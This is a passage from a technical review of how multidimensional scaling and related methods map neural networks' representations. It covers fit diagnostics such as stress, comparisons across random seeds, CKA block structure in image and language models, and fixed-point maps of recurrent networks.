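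This freedom can also destroy information when the data form clusters. Suppose every distance within a cluster is smaller than every distance between clusters. A map can then put each cluster at a single point, which makes all the distances within clusters 0. If there are two or three clusters, the map can also make all the distances between them equal. Neither change breaks the order, since disparities may be tied even where the original distances differ, so the stress is exactly 0.

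In network A, the cat and the dog would merge into one point and the car and the truck into another. A's true rectangle also has zero stress, so a run that starts there stays there. But with hundreds of inputs in many dimensions, a faithful flat map usually puts some distances in the wrong order. The collapsed map then has lower stress, so a better search for the minimum is more likely to find it.

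A collapsed map also doesn't show how well separated the clusters are. If A's rectangle measured 1 by 1.01 instead of 1 by 3, the same two-point map would still have zero stress. Collapse is a serious risk for image classifiers, whose later layers often group inputs tightly by class. Ratio scaling is the better default for neural networks because distances between activations are exact numbers.

### Checking the fit

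A Shepard diagram shows which distances are wrong, which a single stress value doesn't. It plots every pair of points with its original distance on one axis and its map distance on the other. For a perfect ratio map, the pairs fall on a straight line through the origin. Wide scatter at short original distances means the map is unreliable about close neighbours, even if it places the large groups well. A collapsed non-metric map shows up as a staircase with very few steps.

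*The Fit of MDS and Unfolding Solutions* describes stress per point, which measures how well the map fits each point. One way to compute it is to average the squared errors over all pairs that include the point. On the SMACOF map of the hub example, this average is 0.0135 for the hub and 0.0075 for each outer network, so the hub's position is the least reliable. *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (2020), a guide for linguists, recommends the same kind of check for finding outliers. If a network has high stress per point, its neighbours on the map may not be its neighbours in the original matrix.

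The guide also recommends plotting stress against the number of dimensions and choosing the number beyond which stress hardly falls. Adding a dimension never raises the lowest possible stress, since a flat map is also a three-dimensional map with a third coordinate of 0. If the computed stress does rise, the algorithm has stopped at a poor local minimum. In classical MDS, however, an added axis can worsen the fit if the distances are not Euclidean.

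Another check is to leave out one point at a time, redraw the map and see how far the other points move. For a map of networks, this shows whether the arrangement depends on a single unusual network.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Kruskal described a stress of 0.2 as poor, 0.1 as fair, 0.05 as good and 0.025 as excellent. Researchers still use these labels, including in the room acoustics experiment. But stress tends to rise with the number of points. A flat map of 10 points has 20 coordinates to fit 45 distances, whereas one of 100 points has 200 coordinates to fit 4,950.

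Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, measured the effect by scaling random numbers in two dimensions, 1,000 times for each number of points. The average stress was:

| Points | Ordinal scaling | Interval scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.298 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

With six points, ordinal scaling of pure noise gives a stress that is nearly "good" on Kruskal's scale. With 100 points, a stress of 0.25 is "poor" on that scale but far below what noise would give.

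Borg also tested whether high stress means a wrong map. He placed points at random in a square, added errors to the distances between them and checked how well MDS recovered the original positions. With 20 points and errors that varied about as much as the distances, interval scaling had an average stress of 0.182, close to "poor". But after alignment, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Adding points raised the stress but improved the recovery, because the errors averaged out.

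This result is less reassuring for maps of networks, because Borg's points really did lie in a plane and all the stress came from noise. Distances between artificial networks contain little noise when they are computed from many inputs, so high stress then usually means that the networks differ along more than two dimensions. Adding more networks won't remove the error that comes from flattening those dimensions.

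Comparing the stress with that of random numbers is a weak test, because almost any real data set has enough structure to pass. Mair, Borg and Rusch (2016), in *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*, recommend using several diagnostics and emphasize permutation tests. These shuffle the actual data, draw a new map each time and count how often the shuffled stress is as low as the real one. In one of their examples, a map of nine ratings of managers had a stress of 0.241 and a p-value of 0.29, so it did not fit significantly better than shuffled distances. In another, a map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress had a stress of 0.184 and a p-value below 0.001.

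For a map of networks, one can get a baseline by shuffling the inputs separately in each network and recomputing all the distances, as Williams and colleagues did for their maps. A low p-value shows that the distances have some structure that a map can capture, but not that the map is accurate.

### Stress depends on the size of the map

Enlarging a map changes nothing about its shape, but it changes normalised stress. If every map distance is multiplied by α, raw stress becomes

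Σδᵢⱼ² − 2αΣδᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + α²Σdᵢⱼ²,

which is a parabola in α. Doubling the SMACOF map of the hub example raises its normalised stress from 0.06 to 1. Shrinking the whole map to a single point also gives 1.

SMACOF finds the best size automatically, so the effect of size on stress matters mainly when comparing maps from different methods. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, mapped 22 data sets using MDS, t-SNE and random placement of points. MDS should have the lowest stress and the random maps the highest. Normalised stress gave this order in only 4% of cases. When they enlarged every map tenfold, the random map had the lowest stress in 79% of cases.

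Their solution, scale-normalised stress, is to choose the best α before computing the stress. Setting the slope of the parabola to zero gives

α = Σδᵢⱼdᵢⱼ / Σdᵢⱼ².

(Both their papers print Σδᵢⱼ² in the denominator, which does not minimise the stress.) With scale-normalised stress, the expected order appeared in 91% of cases, whatever the size of the maps. The correction also changed the results of an earlier survey of mapping methods. t-SNE ranked last of five methods on about 70% of the data sets under normalised stress, but second on about 70% under scale-normalised stress.

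### Two dimensions or twenty

Williams and colleagues tested how well Euclidean space can preserve distances between networks. They applied SMACOF to two sets of Procrustes angles, one between 48 regions of the mouse brain and the other between 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101. For each pair, they divided the larger of the original and map distances by the smaller. A ratio of 1.05 means the map distance is about 5% too long or too short.

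Two dimensions gave a highly distorted map, but the distortion fell quickly as Williams and colleagues added more. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the classifiers. They judged about 20 dimensions to be sufficient.

The brain regions were first embedded in 20 dimensions, then plotted along the two directions with the most variance, found with PCA. This plot differed clearly from a map made directly in two dimensions. In the PCA plot, anatomically related regions lay close together, and the first axis separated the cortex from the areas below it.

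A direct two-dimensional map, if the algorithm finds the best one, has the lowest stress of any flat map, so starting from 20 dimensions and projecting with PCA doesn't make the picture more accurate overall. But it makes the errors easier to understand. PCA can only shorten the distances in the 20-dimensional embedding, while a direct map stretches some distances and shrinks others. We can also calculate how much variance the PCA picture leaves out. However, PCA can hide an outlier in the middle of a group, as in the example of the input above the plane.

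If the embedding were exact, PCA would give the same picture as classical MDS of the original distances. With errors of 5 to 10%, the two should usually be similar, so classical MDS is a way to draw the picture with less computation. The 20 coordinates are more useful for analyses that don't need a picture, such as predicting the networks' accuracy. Williams and colleagues recommend them over a two-dimensional map for this kind of modelling.

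### Rotating and aligning maps

Stress depends only on distances, so rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change its stress. The horizontal axis of a SMACOF map therefore has no inherent meaning. PCA chooses its axes by variance, but an axis may not correspond to one property of the networks. If two directions have equal variance, as in the square of network D, PCA's choice between them is arbitrary.

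Separate maps of the same points therefore need aligning before comparison by eye. Procrustes alignment uses the same rotation or reflection that defines Procrustes distance. For two centred maps X and Y, if the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, multiplying X by UVᵀ gives the best match to Y. Some researchers also rescale one map, which makes sense when only shape matters.

Aligning embeddings works best before reducing them to two dimensions, because two flat pictures may show different directions of the same space. Williams and colleagues aligned the embeddings of their classifiers for five layers before drawing them with PCA. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, aligned 15-dimensional maps of inputs from different layers so that a viewer can follow the same images from one layer to the next.

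Alignment always finds the best match, so even unrelated maps look somewhat alike after it. Borg aligned pairs of random maps and found that their coordinates had an average correlation of 0.44 when each map had 10 points and 0.14 when each had 100. A correlation of 0.5 between two maps of ten networks is therefore weak evidence that the maps agree.

### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Olah's maps of networks used t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve long distances. It converts the distance δ from a point to each other point into a weight proportional to exp(−δ²/2σ²), where σ is larger for points in sparse regions. It then arranges the map so that a similar calculation on the map distances gives similar weights. If σ is 1, a neighbour at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61, one at distance 3 has 0.01, and one at distance 6 has about 0.00000002. The last two weights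 are close to zero, so t-SNE does little to make the map show that one point is twice as far away as the other. t-SNE can also show clusters that do not exist in the data.

UMAP builds a weighted graph that links each point to its neighbours, then looks for a map with a similar graph. Researchers disagree about how well it preserves larger structures. Li and Scheidegger describe it as reliable for global structure, while Smelser and colleagues class it with t-SNE as a local method. On the 24 data sets from 2025, UMAP had lower scale-normalised stress than MDS in only 1% of comparisons. For distances, this supports classing UMAP as a local method.

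Two dimensions can be too few even to preserve neighbours. For one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, Li and Scheidegger found that UMAP's mismatch kept falling until the map had eight dimensions. They also showed that UMAP can tear a continuous surface when the map has too few dimensions to hold it. A gap in a UMAP picture may therefore be a tear rather than a real boundary between groups.

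These methods are useful for maps of thousands of inputs, when the question is which inputs a layer treats as neighbours.

### Axes with a meaning

Distances alone can't show what a layer's dimensions mean. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a representation in which a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car. The reason could be that dogs and cows are alive, or natural, or similar in shape. The paper's method approximates a table of similarities S by WWᵀ, where W has one row per input, one column per dimension and no negative entries. Rotating W would usually make some entries negative, so the axes are no longer arbitrary.

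For example, suppose similarity counts how many of four properties two inputs share: being an animal, being a vehicle, being small for its kind and being large for its kind. The cat has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with the dog, 1 with the car and 0 with the truck. The only non-negative solution with four dimensions has one dimension for each property. For the same table, PCA would give two directions of equal variance, and any rotation of them would fit equally well.

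Mahner and colleagues choose the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and checking how well the others predict them. They applied the method to human judgements, brain recordings and the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268. The method explained a median of 88% of the variance in similarity across the densely sampled data sets. They repeated each analysis from 30 random starts, and the average reliability of the dimensions was above 0.82 for every data set.

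In simulations, the method recovered the true dimensions less well when most inputs belonged to many dimensions. It also requires non-negative similarities, so it can't use a centred Gram matrix directly. A person still has to decide what the inputs that score highly on a dimension have in common.

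## What the maps show about layers and random seeds

### Maps of inputs at successive depths

Maps of inputs are easiest to read for image classifiers, because a colour can mark each photograph's class. In the early layers of a trained classifier, the colours overlap, and in later layers they form separate groups. Mehrer and colleagues drew such maps for two networks with nine convolutional layers each by applying stress-based MDS to the correlation distances among their 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In both networks, the ten classes became more distinct with depth.

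They also measured the grouping without a map, using a clustering index:

(between − within) / (between + within),

where "between" is the average distance between inputs of different classes and "within" is the average distance between inputs of the same class. The index is 0 if class makes no difference to the distances and 1 if every class shrinks to a single point. With animals and vehicles as the classes, it is 0.51 for network A in the four-input example. For network C it is −0.18, because two inputs of the same kind lie 3 apart and an animal and a vehicle only 2.08 apart on average.

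Classes can form separate groups on a map even before the network is trained. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to map 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and calculated what share of each digit's six nearest neighbours on the map belonged to its own class. The average was 89% for the raw pixels and still 84% for the last hidden layer of a network with random, untrained weights. Different digits already look different, and random weights preserve much of that difference. Training greatly improved the separation, but measuring how much of it was learned requires a comparison with the untrained network.

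The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted input, can also shape a map. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah used PCA to map MNIST digits in a layer with only five sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1, so most digits lie near the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and the map looks like a projection of that cube. Rectified linear units often output exactly zero, which puts many points at the origin or along the axes. Their map looks like a set of spokes, which Olah calls "spouts". These shapes are clearest in layers with few units, and a reader could easily mistake the corners or spokes for categories of input.

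Maps sometimes show unexpected groupings. Olah also mapped a translation network's representations of English sentences, taken from just before the network produced the French version. The sentences grouped mainly by their first word, possibly because the network was about to choose the first French word and the first English word was the most useful information for that choice.

### Ten seeds of one design

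To find out how much the random seed matters, Mehrer and colleagues trained ten All-CNN-C networks on the same photographs in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The networks performed almost equally well, with accuracies from 84.4% to 85.9%.

Ten networks with nine layers each give 90 first-level distance matrices. Mehrer and colleagues compared every pair of these matrices, applied MDS to the resulting 90-by-90 second-level matrix and drew a line through the layers of each network. The ten points for layer 1 lie close together, and the lines spread apart with depth. In the later layers, a layer is more similar to other layers of its own network than to the same layer in a network with another seed.

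That can be true even though Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA can reliably match a layer to its counterpart in a network trained from another seed. The counterpart only has to be the closest layer in the other network, and layers in the original layer's own network can be closer still.

Mehrer and colleagues measured the spread by squaring the Pearson correlation between two first-level matrices, which gives the share of variance the distances have in common. The average over the 45 pairs of networks fell to 44% in the last layer of All-CNN-C, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. In a second network design with seven layers, it fell to 71%.

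The decline is not always steady. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the shared variance was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, then rose to 84% in the layer before the output.

For comparison, the researchers split the CIFAR-10 training photographs into two halves and trained networks on each half from the same starting weights. Replacing all the training photographs with others from the same classes reduced the shared variance about as much as changing the random seed did.

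### Where the seeds differ

The figure of 44% depends on two choices. One is the distance measure, and the other is whether to compare single photographs or the average response to each class. For the last layer of All-CNN-C, the shared variance is:

| | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between 1,000 photographs | 44% | 74% |
| Distances between 10 class averages | 88% | 95% |

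When Mehrer and colleagues averaged random groups of photographs instead of classes, the shared variance was significantly lower, with a 95% interval from 14% to 81%. Averaging alone therefore does not explain the full increase in agreement.

The classes are therefore arranged in largely the same way across networks, but the arrangement of photographs within a class differs, such as which cats lie close together. When the researchers used only distances within classes, agreement between the networks fell with depth about as much as it did for all distances. Pairs from the same class make up only 10% of the 499,500 distances, but a cat's position among the cats also affects its distance to every dog and truck.

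A likely reason is that training rewards a network for naming the right class but does little to constrain how it arranges images within that class. Mehrer and colleagues support this with a correlation of −0.92 between a layer's clustering index and the agreement between seeds. This is weak evidence, because it comes from nine layers in a fixed order, and any two quantities that change steadily with depth would correlate strongly. Their correlation of −0.91 between accuracy and agreement during training has the same problem. Agreement was high after the first pass through the training photographs, fell as accuracy rose, and levelled off after about 50 passes.

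The researchers also trained ten networks at each of nine rates of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. At a rate of 60%, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 65%, and the classes were also more tightly clustered. Tight clusters therefore don't cause disagreement by themselves. If the class averages are arranged similarly across seeds, pulling each photograph closer to its class average can make the distances more alike. At a rate of 80%, the clusters were tighter still but the agreement fell, because the class averages were less similar across networks (74% instead of 88%).

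The higher agreement with Euclidean distance may arise partly because the same photographs activate both networks strongly. Agreement was lower when the researchers first scaled all responses to the same length. The measured similarity between seeds depends on the distance measure and the level of averaging, so none of the four percentages is the true similarity. A claim that seeds agree or disagree means little unless it specifies both.

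Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists treat networks like participants in an experiment and draw conclusions from a group of them. When a single network matches brain data well, part of the match may be due to its random seed.

### Layers as a path

Lange and colleagues, who mapped the layers of one network as a path from pixels to labels, also studied the path's shape. Their classifier was a residual network (ResNet), which consists of blocks that each add their result to their own input. Each point on the path is the output of one block. They computed the angular CKA between every pair of points using 1,000 test photographs, placed the points in 15 dimensions with MDS, and used PCA to plot them in two.

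A flat picture of an ordered path often bends into an arch whatever the layers do, so the shape of the path on the map is not strong evidence. However, Lange and colleagues also calculated its angles directly from the Gram matrices, without using the map. Three successive stops form a triangle on a sphere. If the middle stop is at distances b and c from its neighbours, and the neighbours are a apart, the angle θ at the middle stop is given by

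cos θ = (cos a − cos b cos c) / (sin b sin c).

A straight path has an angle of 180 degrees at every stop. In the running example, the path from A through D to C is straight because D is halfway. If the path goes from D to E instead, a, c and the angle at D are all 90 degrees.

In the trained ResNet, almost every angle was close to 90 degrees. The angles started slightly above 90 degrees and moved closer to it during training, although Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the path. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always at right angles, which may explain why the angles are close to 90 degrees, but not why training brings them closer. The path was also jagged under the other distances the researchers tried, including Procrustes distance.

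They then split each step into progress towards the labels and sideways movement. Each 0.1 radians of progress (about 6 degrees) came with roughly 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of sideways movement, so a typical step points about 72 degrees away from the direction of the labels. The ratio was similar in ResNets and in VGG networks, an older design without the added connections. Before training, the layers moved away from the pixels but made no progress towards the labels. Progress appeared within a few training steps, and the last layers eventually pointed most directly at the labels.

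Lange and colleagues offer three explanations for such an indirect route:

- The distances may not reflect how hard it is to compute one representation from another. The path could then be short by a more suitable measure.
- Networks may really be inefficient. If so, researchers could train them to take shorter paths and see whether they perform better or worse.
- The design of the network may prevent a block from moving straight towards the labels. The researchers think this must be at least partly true, because the space of Gram matrices has more dimensions than a block has parameters. For 1,000 photographs, it has about 499,500.

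The detour is also poor evidence that networks are inefficient, because an early layer couldn't follow the direct route without having solved the whole task. Every point on that route is a weighted sum of the pixels' Gram matrix and the labels' Gram matrix. A layer there would be equivalent to the pixels and the correct labels side by side, with the labels' weight growing along the route. Even a tenth of the way along, the layer would contain every correct label.

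### Block structure and its cause

In large networks, many layers can have nearly identical representations. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) calculated the CKA similarity between all pairs of layers in ResNets of different widths and depths and plotted the values as heatmaps. In wide or deep networks, the heatmap contains a large square of high values covering a long run of layers, which they called the block structure. On a map of layers, such a run would appear as a tight cluster.

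The block structure seems to depend on how large the network is relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only part of CIFAR-10, narrower networks developed it too. It appeared in every training run of the large networks, although its exact position varied.

The cause becomes clearer when CKA is written in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of one layer, μⱼ the variance along component j of the other, and θᵢⱼ the angle between the two components, each taken as a list of values across the inputs. Then

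CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²),

with the sum in the numerator running over all pairs of components. If one component holds nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA is close to cos² θ₁₁ and everything else in the layers hardly counts. Layers inside the block had such a dominant component, and it stayed almost the same from layer to layer. Removing it nearly eliminated the block.

Between seeds, however, the block layers were very dissimilar, while layers outside the block still resembled their counterparts. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) later traced both findings to a small number of photographs, whose values on the dominant component were orders of magnitude larger than those of most photographs. These photographs had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another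 run of the same design. A solid blue image activated the first network much more strongly than the second, and a solid white image had the opposite effect.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of photographs with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

The four-input example shows how dominant inputs can make two seeds look unrelated. Suppose A has the extra unit from earlier, with a value of 20 for the truck, and a second copy of A instead has a unit with a value of 20 for the cat. The two networks are otherwise identical, but their CKA is only 0.13. A map of large networks could therefore place two seeds far apart mainly because they respond strongly to different background colours. This is less likely to explain the 44% that Mehrer and colleagues reported, since correlation distance doesn't depend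 on the strength of a response.

The layers in the block do add little to the classification, even if their high CKA exaggerates how similar they are. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy hardly improved from one layer of the block to the next. They could also delete several residual blocks from this part of the network with little loss of accuracy.

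The block is not necessary for good performance either. Penalising the first component whenever it held more than 20% of the variance eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, and varying the colours of the training photographs weakened the block. Several of the training methods that reduced the block also made the representations more similar across seeds.

A representation can keep changing after its distance matrix has stabilized. In one network, some of the matrix's pattern was visible after the first of 300 passes through the data, and the pattern changed little after the twentieth. But the photographs that dominated it kept changing until much later.

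### Blocks in language models

Language models also have blocks of similar layers. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) finds a large block of middle layers in the CKA tables of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The first two layers and the last one differ from this block. *CAST* (2025) describes three blocks, for early, middle and late layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers where the representation changes most sharply stay the same when the input texts change but differ from model to model.

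Some similarity between neighbouring layers is inevitable, because each transformer block adds its output to its input. Dominant inputs could explain much of the remaining similarity, and in a language model the dominant input is often a token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when activations were averaged over all tokens, essentially any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. This was no longer the case once the first position was left out. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, one or two principal components dominated at the same middle depths where very large activations appeared. Models without such activations needed hundreds of components at every depth.

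A block in a language model's table is therefore convincing only if it remains after removing the first token and any dominant directions. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to photographs.

### Do language models diverge with depth?

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, avoided the first-token problem by recording activations only at the last token of each text. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts with the closest activations by cosine distance. They then counted how many of these neighbours two layers shared. Unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance.

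For one text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. A text's neighbours can therefore change completely between layers of the same model even if CKA shows a large block, because CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions.

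In every pair of models, layers matched best with layers at about the same proportional depth, such as 30% of the way through. Wolfram and Schein tested this with a method that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers, and the largest p-value for any pair was 0.005.

The language models did not become less similar to each other with depth, unlike the image classifiers of Mehrer and colleagues. The difference in measures doesn't easily explain this, because the image classifiers disagreed precisely about close neighbours within a class. The difference in tasks is a more plausible reason. An image classifier only has to sort photographs into a few classes, whereas a language model has to predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, which leaves it much less freedom in how to arrange the texts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by comparing both sets of networks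 with the same measure.

The choice of inputs also affects how similar two models appear. Wolfram and Schein compared the original Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google trained further to follow instructions. The two were similar at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that contained instructions.

Image transformers can become more similar to one another with depth, so divergence with depth is not a general rule. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares models that analyse microscope images of tissue, describing each image by a special token that collects information about the whole image. The similarity between two of the models, UNI2-H and GigaPath, rose from 0.82 in the early layers to 0.93 in the late ones. This trend depended strongly on how the researchers summarised the tokens, so it doesn't show that transformers generally converge.

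The separation of inputs by label, however, seems to carry over to language models. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) correlates a model's similarity matrix with two ideal matrices, one based on categories of meaning and one that places inputs with different output labels as far apart as possible. The match with the label-based matrix was generally strongest near the output, while structure based on meaning could still be visible in earlier layers.

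### Paths and interventions in language models

The right-angled turns that Lange and colleagues reported are harder to check against existing work. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) also measured turns in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, but they followed one prompt at a time through the activations of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They could do this because, within each model, all layers have the same width and each adds to the one before. The average turn, where 0 means a straight path, was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning and analogy prompts, and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for small changes of wording.

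Pandey and colleagues suggest that more complex computation bends the path more. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the layers or used random weights. But for most prompts they averaged over all tokens, including the first, and the prompts were only 5 to 15 tokens long, so a very large first-token vector could make the result depend on prompt length. Repeating the analysis without that token, on prompts of equal length, would be a better test. These paths also describe single inputs, so they can't confirm or refute a result about distances between whole layers.

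*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* examines how a map changes when models are trained for reasoning. The researchers computed CKA between sites throughout each model and reduced the table with a diffusion map, which finds coordinates from a random walk between similar points. They then compared the first coordinate before and after training in six pairs of models. Its overall course through the layers stayed similar, but in each pair it shifted most within a span covering 15 to 35% of the layers.

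They then copied the weights of this span from the reasoning model into a related model trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on average on the mathematics problems they had used to find the span, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying the same number of layers from outside the span reduced accuracy on average. Choosing the span by its shift on the map also worked better than choosing it by changes in the CKA table or in the size of the weights, both of which gave lower average accuracy in all 18 comparisons.

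This is much stronger evidence than a picture alone, but the method's success depends on which problems are used to find the span. When the researchers used the competition problems, the span outperformed randomly placed spans in only three of six models for one set and one of six for the other.

### Seeds of language models

Training a language model many times is expensive, so evidence about seeds comes mostly from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the order of the training texts as well as the starting weights. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, in the models' performance and in the linguistic information in their representations, but a few runs were clear outliers.

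Two other studies mapped small models using measures other than distances between activations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses MDS to place each seed according to how attention to the previous token developed during training. Smaller models were relatively different from the others, while larger ones were more alike, even across designs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP to map each of four seeds separately, based on how strongly parts of the model respond to small changes in the data. The maps have the same large-scale shape but differ in detail, much as Mehrer and colleagues found for classes and single photographs.

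For models that differ only in their random seed, the best layer to compare depends on what is being predicted. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested this with BERT and SmolLM2 on classifying sentences as positive or negative. Distances between the deepest hidden layers best predicted how much two models' outputs differed. Combining layers from the whole network worked better for predicting differences in accuracy.

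## What the maps show about architectures

Two networks with the same architecture can differ because of their random seeds, so testing whether architecture matters requires many networks of each architecture. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks and mapped them in two ways (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019).

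### Recurrent networks grouped by design

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. It keeps a list of activations, called its state, and computes each new state from the old one and the current input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used four architectures, or forms of F. The simplest is the vanilla network. The other three (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) have gates, extra units that control how much of the old state to keep. They combined each architecture with two activation functions (rectified linear, and tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1), three widths and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the resulting 96 configurations (4 × 2 × 3 × 4) from 30 seeds. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration, so a design is unlikely to stand out just because its learning rate was poorly chosen.

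The tasks were:

- Memory: three inputs occasionally send a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the latest pulse on its own input.
- Sine wave: a constant input sets the frequency of a wave that the network must produce.
- Integration: two noisy signals arrive together, and the network must add up one of them over time while ignoring the other. A separate input indicates which one to add up.

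LSTMs with rectified linear units trained badly on the sine wave task, and the researchers left them out. The other networks all reached a low error.

To compare two networks, the researchers recorded each network's states on the same test sequences, used PCA to keep about 95% of the variance in each, and applied canonical correlation analysis. PCA removes weak directions, which would otherwise count as much as strong ones. The distance was one minus the average canonical correlation, and the researchers used MDS to turn the distances into two-dimensional maps.

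On all three tasks, the networks formed groups by architecture and by activation function. The maps coloured by architecture included only tanh networks, and those coloured by activation function included only vanilla networks. Canonical correlations ignore uneven stretching of the representations, but the result does not depend on this, because CKA is sensitive to such stretching and gave similar groups.

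Williams and colleagues later criticised these maps as highly distorted because they place the distances directly into two dimensions. The gaps between groups are therefore unreliable. The groups themselves are harder to explain as distortion, since MDS is given only the distances, not the networks' designs.

### Fixed points and a second set of maps

A fixed point is a state h that does not change while the input x stays constant, so that h = F(h, x). Maheswaranathan and colleagues also treated states that change very slowly as fixed points. A network pushed slightly away from a stable fixed point returns to it, but if the point is unstable in some direction, a push in that direction moves the network farther away.

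In the memory task, the three outputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, which a typical network stored as eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Between the corners were fixed points with one, two or three unstable directions, which steered the network towards the correct corner after a new pulse.

The researchers turned this structure into a table for each network by starting the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recording which fixed point it moved to. They put every network's fixed points in the same order, based on its outputs there, and took the Euclidean distance between the tables. On a map made from these distances, networks of different designs were much more alike.

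For the sine wave, each frequency had one fixed point, and a small push away from it grew into an oscillation at roughly the required frequency. Networks with the same design did not group together on the map. For integration, the fixed points lay roughly along a line, and the position on the line recorded the running total. The researchers linked neighbouring fixed points into a graph for each network and compared the graphs. In this comparison, the networks no longer grouped strongly by architecture, but they still grouped by activation function.

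The designs also differed in how they stored the running total, a difference the graphs do not show. Vanilla networks kept it along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over many.

### What can be inferred from the two maps

The same networks can form groups on one map and not on the other without contradiction. Suppose a network stores the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one unit. A second network stores them as 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, because its activation function levels off. The two units have a correlation of 0.82, so the networks are 0.18 apart by canonical correlation. But a graph that links each stored number to the next is the same chain in both networks, because the activation function changes the spacing of the states but not their order. The distance between the graphs is therefore 0.

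Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the geometry varies with the network's design, while the underlying computation is often the same. The claim about geometry is well supported, but the claim about computation needs more care, because a distance that ignores enough detail will make any set of networks look alike. For example, a distance based only on whether a network solves its task would put all the successful networks at one point.

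The memory task almost requires eight stable states, since a network without them would eventually forget some combination of pulses. Finding those states in different networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks share a mechanism. The task constrains the transitions between states less, so similar transitions are better evidence. A stronger test would add networks known to solve the task differently and check whether the fixed-point map separates them from the others.

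The method is also biased towards finding agreement between networks. It can compare two tables only if they have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number. These were under 10% of the total, but by this measure they were the most clearly different.

The two kinds of distance have different units, so comparing how spread out the points look on the two maps is not informative. The clustering index of Mehrer and colleagues has no units, so it would be better to apply it to each second-level matrix, with designs in place of photograph classes. A drop in the index from one matrix to the other would measure how much of the grouping disappeared.

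### Trained and untrained networks

The researchers also gave the inputs of the integration task to vanilla networks that had never been trained. Trained and untrained networks with rectified linear units were on average closer to each other than to tanh networks when distance was measured by canonical correlation. The choice of activation function therefore affected this distance more than learning the task did.

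A likely reason is that even random recurrent weights carry forward much of a simple input, just as random weights in an image classifier preserve the difference between handwritten digits. The comparison shows that a short distance between two networks is not enough to conclude that they do the same thing. It covered only one task and the simplest architecture, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. A map of trained networks should include some untrained ones of each design so that readers can judge the size of the other distances.

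The result also matters for neuroscience. Researchers often compare the activations of trained networks with brain recordings, and a good match could come from the choice of activation function instead of the task.

### Two thousand image classifiers

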